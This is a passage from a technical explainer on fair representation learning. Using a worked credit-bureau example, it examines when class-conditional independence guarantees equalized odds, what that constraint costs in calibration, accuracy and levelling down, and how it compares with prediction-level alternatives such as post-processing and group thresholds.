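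Earlier decisions can also leave some labels missing, which is known as the selective labels problem. Suppose half of each group's repayers have strong paperwork and half have weak paperwork, and the encoder gives a high code to 90% of those with strong paperwork and 50% of those with weak paperwork. Then 70% of all repayers in each group have a high code. But if a previous lender approved every repayer in group 0 and only those with strong paperwork in group 1, the share among repayers with repayment records is 70% in group 0 and 90% in group 1.

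The goal of class-conditional training on these records would be to close that 20-point gap. If it did so by giving a high code to only 70% of group 1's strong repayers, the two groups would match among the borrowers on record. But among all applicants who would repay, 70% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 would have a high code, so the training would have created a 10-point gap where none existed.

### Harmless inputs that combine

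Even if the codes meet the independence condition exactly, the guarantee can fail when the bank has other data. Suppose the earlier coin flips U and V, which always agree in group 0 and always disagree in group 1 (V = U XOR A), are unrelated to repayment. The bureau can safely release U to a bank that has no other data, but a bank that already has V can combine the two to identify everyone's group.

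Lechner and colleagues use the same construction for part of their Theorem 3. They show that two sets of features can each allow no gap alone but allow the largest possible gap when combined. So auditing a bureau's data and a bank's data separately can't establish that the combined data are safe.

The chain rule for mutual information gives the exact requirement:

I(Z,V;A|Y) = I(Z;A|Y) + I(V;A|Y,Z).

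If the bureau has made the first term on the right zero, the extra input V is safe only when the second term is also zero, meaning that V gives the bank no further information about a person's group once the label and code are fixed. In the coin example, V determines the group once U is known.

An extra input can also make error rates unequal when a bank only wants accuracy. Lechner and colleagues construct a population of twelve people, with three in each combination of group and label. On the original features, the most accurate classifier wrongly approves one of the three unqualified people in each group. They then add a feature that is true of one person in each combination, so on its own it doesn't help predict group or label. Combined with the other features, it lets the classifier correct its mistake in one group but not the other, so the false positive rates become 0% and 33%.

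Adding the same kind of feature instead closes the gap if the classifier's only mistakes are in one group and the feature corrects them. An auditor therefore can't judge whether a feature is fair without knowing what other inputs the classifier uses.

### Giving the classifier the group itself

Parikh and colleagues assume that neither the classifier nor its threshold uses A. But even a bank with no wish to discriminate has a reason to use A, because it can make decisions more accurate. With the original three codes, code 1 is equally common among repayers and defaulters, so the chance that someone with code 1 repays is their group's base rate, which is 60% in group 0 and 30% in group 1. The most accurate rule that uses A therefore approves people with code 1 in group 0 and refuses them in group 1.

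| Most accurate rule | Error rate | True positive rates | False positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the group: approve only code 2 | 23.5% | 60% and 60% | 10% and 10% |
| With the group: a different threshold for each | 20.5% | 90% and 60% | 40% and 10% |

Knowing the group reduces errors by 3 points and creates a gap of 30 points. A proxy such as a postcode would produce some of the same improvement and part of the same gap. A later change in base rates alone wouldn't remove the gap if the bank kept its thresholds, because Asiaee and Aryan's result for fixed classifiers also covers classifiers that use A. Group-specific thresholds can also close a gap, as in the method of Hardt and colleagues, but then the fairness comes from the thresholds, not the representation.

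### Fine-tuning the encoder

A bank that receives both the encoder and the applicants' records can fine-tune the encoder, which means training it further on the bank's own task. This produces a new representation that is a different function of X. The proof does not cover the new representation, because the bank can now use information in the records that the old codes left out.

Fine-tuning for accuracy can also lead the encoder to restore the group information that the adversary removed, since that information can reduce errors. Ordinary training can do this if X reveals the group, and without an adversary the objective doesn't penalize it.

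Whether the guarantee still holds after further training depends on where that training takes place. If the bank adds layers that read only the finished codes, those layers are a downstream classifier, and the guarantee covers them however many there are. If it inserts small trainable modules inside the encoder, they can use information that later layers would have removed, so the guarantee no longer holds. Creager's transfer test kept the encoder frozen, so its results don't show what happens after fine-tuning. A bureau that wants to keep its guarantee can release the codes instead of the encoder. Otherwise, someone has to repeat the within-class probes on the fine-tuned version.

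### Groups within groups

Alignment by sex and alignment by age don't add up to alignment for every combination of the two. Suppose the four combinations are equally common among repayers, and the encoder gives a high code to these shares:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Women | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Both sexes | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Among repayers, adversaries that predict sex or age group from the code do no better than chance. But if a bank approves applicants with high codes, its approval rates for younger men and younger women differ by 40 percentage points. As with the coin flips, the code is independent of each attribute alone but not of the two together.

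The proof still works when A stands for a combination of attributes, as Parikh and colleagues allow, so the bureau can treat the four combinations as four groups and align them all within each label class. The difficulty is again small cells, because three yes-or-no attributes and a yes-or-no label already divide the data into 16 cells.

Creager describes a more flexible method that gives each sensitive attribute its own coordinate in the representation and trains those coordinates to be independent of one another and of the rest of the representation. To protect a combination such as older women, a user deletes the coordinates for age and sex. The encoder needs the attributes only during training. On photographs of celebrities, with three sensitive attributes, the method offered a better trade-off than the competing method for many combinations, but for some it found no solution with a small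 gap.

That method aims at demographic parity, which conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. In medical imaging, *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a single encoder improved fairness across intersecting groups on four diagnostic tasks, in both the predictions and the representations. Such an improvement gives a bureau reason to test the combinations it cares about, since a guarantee for each attribute separately doesn't cover them.

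## What does conditional independence cost, and what are the alternatives?

Even if the bureau meets every premise of the guarantee, the same code will generally indicate a different chance of repayment in each group when base rates differ. The encoder may also have discarded information that predicts repayment. An owner who needs only one fair classifier can often avoid some of these problems by constraining that classifier's predictions instead of the representation.

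### One code, two meanings

With the original three codes, a bank that approves applicants with codes of at least 1 has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 40% in both groups. Out of 100 applicants in group 0, it approves 54 repayers and 16 defaulters, so 77% of those approved repay. Out of 100 in group 1, it approves 27 repayers and 28 defaulters, so only 49% of those approved repay.

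Each code has the same problem:

| Code | How much more common among repayers than defaulters | Chance of repaying, group 0 | Chance of repaying, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 times | 20% | 7% |
| 1 | Equally common | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 6 times | 90% | 72% |

By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone with a given code repays are their group's base odds multiplied by the ratio in the second column. Class-conditional independence makes that ratio the same in both groups. The base odds are 60 to 40 in group 0 and 30 to 70 in group 1, so the odds of repayment are 3.5 times as high in group 0 for every code, except those that occur only among people who repay or only among people who default.

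Calibration within groups therefore fails for any imperfect representation of this kind. If the groups are equally large and the bank assigns code 2 the overall repayment rate of 83%, that estimate is 7 points too low for group 0 and 11 points too high for group 1.

The conflict doesn't even require full independence. Kleinberg and colleagues proved it for scores whose *averages* match within each label class, and Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, recover their result by comparing averages. Let m₁ be a score's average among repayers and m₀ its average among defaulters, each the same in both groups. A calibrated score must average 0.6 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1, so

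0.6 = 0.6·m₁ + 0.4·m₀ and 0.3 = 0.3·m₁ + 0.7·m₀.

Subtracting gives m₁ − m₀ = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every repayer must score 1 and every defaulter 0.

Marginal independence also conflicts with calibration, because a score with the same distribution in both groups can't average 0.6 in one and 0.3 in the other. In practice, it harmed calibration more than class-conditional training did. Parikh and colleagues measured how far each group's average predicted risk was from its actual rate of positives, and took the difference between the groups. On Adult, this difference was 2 points after ordinary training, 15 after class-conditional training and 23 after marginal training. Marginal training had the largest difference on all seven of their tasks.

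Whether this matters depends on how people use the output. A doctor who reads "83%" as a patient's chance of being ill will be misled about both groups, but a bank that only compares codes with a cutoff never uses the number. Parikh and colleagues cite recent work questioning whether the conflict is a problem, and point out that calibrated scores can produce decisions with equal error rates.

In the three-code example, suppose the bank knows each applicant's group and replaces the applicant's code with the chance of repayment that the table lists for that code and group. The new score is calibrated within groups. If the bank lends to everyone with at least a 70% chance, it approves only code 2 in both groups and satisfies equalized odds. If it lends at 50%, it also approves code 1 in group 0, which creates a gap of 30 points. So decisions at one threshold can satisfy equalized odds while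 the score stays calibrated, but the bank is no longer guaranteed equalized odds at every threshold.

### Unequal overall error rates

Equal true and false positive rates don't give the groups equal overall error rates. For the bank above, the earlier formula from Zhao and colleagues gives a difference of 0.3 × |0.4 − 0.1| = 0.09, where 0.3 is the base-rate difference and 0.4 and 0.1 are the false positive and false negative rates. The choice of rule determines which group has more errors:

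| Codes approved | False positive rate | False negative rate | Errors, group 0 | Errors, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 40% | 10% | 22% | 31% |
| Only 2 | 10% | 40% | 28% | 19% |
| 2, and half of code 1 at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Group 1 has more defaulters, so it has a higher error rate when the bank's typical mistake is to approve a defaulter. The third rule equalizes the error rates because its two kinds of mistake are equally common. It makes slightly more errors overall than the second rule, 25% compared with 23.5% if the groups are equally large.

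Approval rates also differ between groups, but by no more than the base rates do. In return, class-conditional independence avoids the minimum total error that marginal independence imposes.

### When does the encoder have to discard useful information?

Let p(X) be the best possible estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying, given the record X. If Z keeps all of X's information about repayment, p(X) is a function of Z. If Z is also independent of the group given the label, the four-step proof applies to p(X), so p(X) satisfies equalized odds.

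An encoder can therefore achieve class-conditional independence without losing information about the label only if the best score already satisfies equalized odds. In that case, the encoder can output that score.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove a related result for marginal independence. They divide an input, such as a medical image, into features caused by the disease and features caused by the sensitive attribute. They call data biased if the second kind helps to predict the label even when the first kind is known. A method is "effective" if it removes information about the attribute that ordinary training would have encoded, and "harmless" if it keeps all the information about the label in the test data. The argument has three steps:

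1. They assume that ordinary training encodes the features needed to predict the label and no others. It then encodes the attribute's features only if the training data are biased, so a method can be effective only on biased training data.
2. They argue that a marginally independent representation can't use the attribute's features. It can then be harmless only if those features are useless in the test data, which means the test data are unbiased.
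3. If the training and test data have the same distribution, they can't be biased and unbiased at once, so no method is both effective and harmless.

Step 2 is too strong, because an encoder can use the attribute's features to offset a difference between groups, as the earlier parity encoder did by giving some of group 0's repayers a low code. But the same conclusion follows from p(X) without step 2. If a marginally independent Z loses nothing, then p(X) is independent of the group, and ordinary training that kept only p(X) would leave no group dependence to remove. The same reasoning applies to class-conditional independence.

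The assumption about ordinary training is more doubtful. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail if a model is underfitted or has too little data, and that removing the attribute might then even improve accuracy by simplifying the task. They doubt that this matters for large models trained on large datasets. The edema experiment suggests that the assumption does fail in practice, because the ordinary network had encoded far more about sex than the diagnosis required. Class-conditional training removed most of the information about sex within each diagnosis, but the AUROC for detecting edema fell by only 0.01.

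### Testing the result on medical images

Jones and colleagues tested their argument on five datasets of chest X-rays, skin photographs and images of the back of the eye. Some datasets record several sensitive attributes, which gave 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased and created three biased versions of each training set by altering half of the positive cases in one group:

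- They blurred the images, so that the disease looked different in that group.
- They deleted the cases, so that the disease seemed rarer.
- They relabelled the cases as healthy.

They ran ordinary training, adversarial training for marginal independence and the class-conditional method of Zhao and colleagues on all four versions, with five random seeds each, for 660 runs. They always tested on unaltered data.

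When the training data were also unaltered, marginal training left accuracy about the same or reduced it in both groups, for all 11 combinations. With biased training data, it helped mainly when the images were blurred and the attribute was easy to predict from the image, in which case it improved accuracy for the group with the blurred images. Where the attribute was hard to predict, marginal training reduced accuracy in both groups. The researchers suggest that the signs of disease and of group membership are harder to separate in those images, so removing the signs of group membership also damages the signs of disease.

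The class-conditional runs, reported in an appendix, followed the same trends. They are weaker evidence about class-conditional independence than they seem, because the adversary's weight was only 0.05, versus 1.0 in the marginal runs. The researchers chose the weights by checking that the adversary did no better than guessing the more common group, but an encoder can pass that check even when a fresh probe can still recover the attribute. The runs show that this kind of training seldom improves accuracy for either group, but not whether it makes error rates more equal, because the researchers didn't report equalized odds gaps.

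### Equality by serving one group worse

Suppose the bureau's records identify every repayer in group 0, but for group 1 they support nothing better than the three codes. To align the groups, the encoder has to discard information about group 0, assigning code 0 to 10% of that group's repayers and 60% of its defaulters. A bank that approves applicants with codes of at least 1 now makes the wrong decision about 22% of group 0, where it could have made no mistakes. Its error rate in group 1 remains 31%.

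This is called levelling down, and it follows from equalized odds itself. Hardt and colleagues show it with ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. A classifier can satisfy equalized odds only at a pair of rates that every group can reach, so at each false positive rate, the best possible true positive rate is that of the group with the lowest curve.

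They consider this a strength. Under the constraint, a bank that predicts one group poorly loses money and so has a reason to collect better data on that group, whereas without it the poor predictions mainly harm the group's own members. The argument is persuasive for a lender that can buy better data, but much less so for a hospital that can't improve its model soon, because patients in the better-served group get worse diagnoses in the meantime and nobody else gets better ones. Jones and colleagues say levelling down is probably unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

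In the best case, equalized odds doesn't make decisions less informative for the group that is harder to predict. Matsui Smola and Smola calculated the most informative decisions that satisfy equalized odds on Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of Californian incomes, with ten random splits of each. They measured informativeness as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In all 30 cases, these decisions were as informative for the harder-to-predict group as the best threshold rule on the same score. But the decisions used randomized thresholds for each group. Training an encoder can do worse, and on the medical images accuracy fell in both groups.

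### Mild and severe cases under the same code

Class-conditional independence can also remove differences that matter within a label class, such as the severity of a disease. Suppose a hospital's label records only whether a patient is ill, and half of group 0's cases are severe, compared with 20% of group 1's. For every 100 cases in each group, the encoder could hide this difference in these ways:

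| What the encoder does | Codes marked severe in each group | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates group 1's cases | 50 | 30 mild cases in group 1 get the severe code |
| Understates group 0's cases | 20 | 30 severe cases in group 0 get the mild code |
| Drops severity | None | Nobody can tell mild from severe |

All three encoders satisfy equalized odds for detecting the illness if they treat healthy people in both groups alike. But if doctors use the codes to decide whom to treat first, the second encoder delays treatment for 30 of the 50 severe cases in group 0. With the first encoder, a severe code is always right in group 0 but right only 40% of the time in group 1. Parikh and colleagues warn of the same loss for other differences among patients with the same diagnosis, such as disease subtypes or additional illnesses.

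If the hospital records severity, it can treat healthy, mild and severe as three labels and align the groups within each. The codes can then represent severity accurately. But if mild cases are harder to detect, the group with more of them will have a lower overall detection rate, as in the earlier example with rates of 70% and 58%. The hospital then has to decide whether that difference is unfair or only reflects a different mix of patients.

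### The price of the last bit of fairness

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* studies how much predictive information a classifier must give up as it approaches equalized odds. It measures usefulness by I(Ŷ;Y), the information that predictions carry about the label, and violation of equalized odds by I(Ŷ;A|Y), the information they carry about the group given the label.

In the earlier example, usefulness and violation both rise when the bank uses the group. With equally large groups, a bank that approves only code 2 has a usefulness of 0.149 nats and no violation. If it also approves code 1 in group 0, its usefulness rises to 0.185 nats and its violation to 0.060. A bank that picks between these rules with equal probability for each applicant, and records which it used, lands halfway between them on both measures. Varying the probabilities gives every point on the line between two rules,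 so the curve of best trade-offs can't fall below any such line. The usefulness lost by removing each further unit of violation therefore stays the same or grows as the violation approaches zero.

The paper also proves that if the inputs X are independent of the group given the label, and every combination of label and group can occur, then no classifier that satisfies equalized odds can be more useful than the best one that ignores the group. Raw records rarely meet the first condition, but the bureau's codes meet it exactly. So if a bank has the codes and the group, any classifier it builds that is more useful than the best one using the codes alone must violate equalized odds.

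In experiments, the shape of the curve varied between datasets. On data from a bank's marketing campaigns, usefulness stayed high until the violation was nearly zero and then dropped steeply, so allowing a very small violation preserved almost all of the usefulness. On Adult and COMPAS, usefulness fell gradually as the violation was reduced. A data owner can't assume either pattern without plotting the curve for its own data.

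Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint*, look for the most useful representation directly. They require equalized odds, limit how much the representation may retain about X, and require that no value of the representation shift the distribution of the sensitive attribute by more than a small amount ε. When ε is small, they can replace mutual information with a quadratic formula and solve the problem using the singular values of a matrix. For a yes-or-no label and attribute, if the limit on X isn't binding, the best representation carries about

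½ · (ε / r)²

nats of information about the label, where r is the correlation between label and attribute. In their numerical example r is about 0.31. At the largest ε they consider, 0.05, the formula gives 0.013 nats, or 2% of what perfect prediction would require.

That low figure reflects what is lost by hiding the group overall as well as within label classes, not what is lost by requiring equalized odds. Zamani and colleagues assume that the data and the attribute are related only through the label, so the raw data and any representation computed from them already satisfy class-conditional independence. The real restriction is ε, which limits *overall* leakage.

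Matsui Smola and Smola examine the same combination without assuming that either kind of independence holds exactly. For a yes-or-no decision, they prove that in each group

parity gap + equalized odds gap ≥ base-rate difference × |TPR − FPR|.

The bank that approves codes of at least 1 meets this bound exactly, since 0.15 + 0 = 0.3 × 0.5. They call their result the impossibility of fair feature learning, but they define fair features as satisfying both marginal and class-conditional independence. Useful features that satisfy only class-conditional independence remain possible.

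### Constraining the predictions instead

Class-conditional independence makes every classifier on Z satisfy equalized odds, but an owner who will use only one classifier doesn't need a guarantee for all of them. Parikh and colleagues suggest adjusting thresholds after training when the representation doesn't have to be aligned.

**Post-processing**, the method of Hardt and colleagues, adjusts a trained classifier's output without retraining it. If that output is yes or no, the bank chooses four approval probabilities, one for each combination of original decision and group. Each group's true and false positive rates are weighted sums of these probabilities, so a linear program can find the probabilities that equalize the rates across groups with the fewest errors.

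The bank that approves codes of at least 1 in group 0 and only code 2 in group 1 has an error rate of 20.5% and a gap of 30 points. The best correction is to refuse a random 23% of the people the bank had approved in group 0 and approve a random 23% of those it had refused in group 1. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 31%, but the bank's error rate rises to 31%. If the bank instead used the codes again and approved only code 2 in both groups, it would satisfy equalized odds with an error rate of 23.5%.

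*Attainability and Optimality* explains that correcting a yes-or-no decision can never beat training a classifier on all the inputs with equalized odds as a constraint, and is often worse, because the decision has already discarded information. Hardt and colleagues proved that post-processing is optimal when it starts from the best possible *score* calculated from the inputs and the group. A bank should therefore keep its scores and adjust them instead of its yes-or-no decisions.

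**Group thresholds** are the simplest way to adjust a score. The bank picks a threshold for each group so that the error rates match. If the scores are continuous, this is enough for equal opportunity, because the bank can move each group's threshold until the true positive rates are equal. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and the groups' ROC curves may not cross at a point with usable error rates. If they don't, the bank has to choose randomly between two thresholds for at least one group, so two people in the same group with the same score can get different decisions.

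**Training penalties** build the constraint into the classifier's objective. The method in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* averages the predicted probabilities for each group within each label class and penalizes differences between the averages. It needs no adversary, and the classifier doesn't need the group after training. With a yes-or-no label, however, a zero penalty guarantees equalized odds only if the bank draws each decision at random with the predicted probability. Suppose all of group 0's repayers score 0.7, while half of group 1's score 0.5 and half score 0.9. Both groups average 0.7, but with a threshold of 0.6, the bank approves every repayer in group 0 and only half of those in group 1.

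Matsui Smola and Smola compared prediction-level methods with three kinds of fair encoder. Their group-threshold program reached the best trade-offs, and a method that trains a classifier under fairness constraints came close when the permitted unfairness was small. Most of the encoders did clearly worse. But the encoders' penalties targeted overall differences between the groups, so the comparison doesn't show how class-conditional encoders would have done. The threshold program also used group membership at decision time.

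That requirement often decides the matter, since Zhao and colleagues point out that the sensitive attribute is often unavailable when a classifier is in use. All these methods need labels and groups for the people in the fitting sample, but they differ in what they need afterwards:

| Method | Needed at decision time | Protection if someone trains a new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional representation | The record, to compute Z | Covers every classifier that uses only Z, up to the remaining dependence |
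| Training penalty on predictions | The record, and the group if the classifier takes it as an input | None |
| Group thresholds or other post-processing | The prediction or score, and the group | None |

The last two methods don't offer this protection because they leave the underlying data or representation unchanged. A hospital that builds and runs its own classifier may not need the protection, so it can avoid aligning a whole representation. The credit bureau does need the protection because it can't control what the bank trains.

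The bureau could still use a prediction-level method if it released only the final decisions. Decisions that satisfy equalized odds would protect applicants in the same way as the earlier two-code representation. But the bank would lose its choice of threshold. If defaults became more expensive, it couldn't switch from approving codes of at least 1 to approving only code 2, because it wouldn't have the codes.
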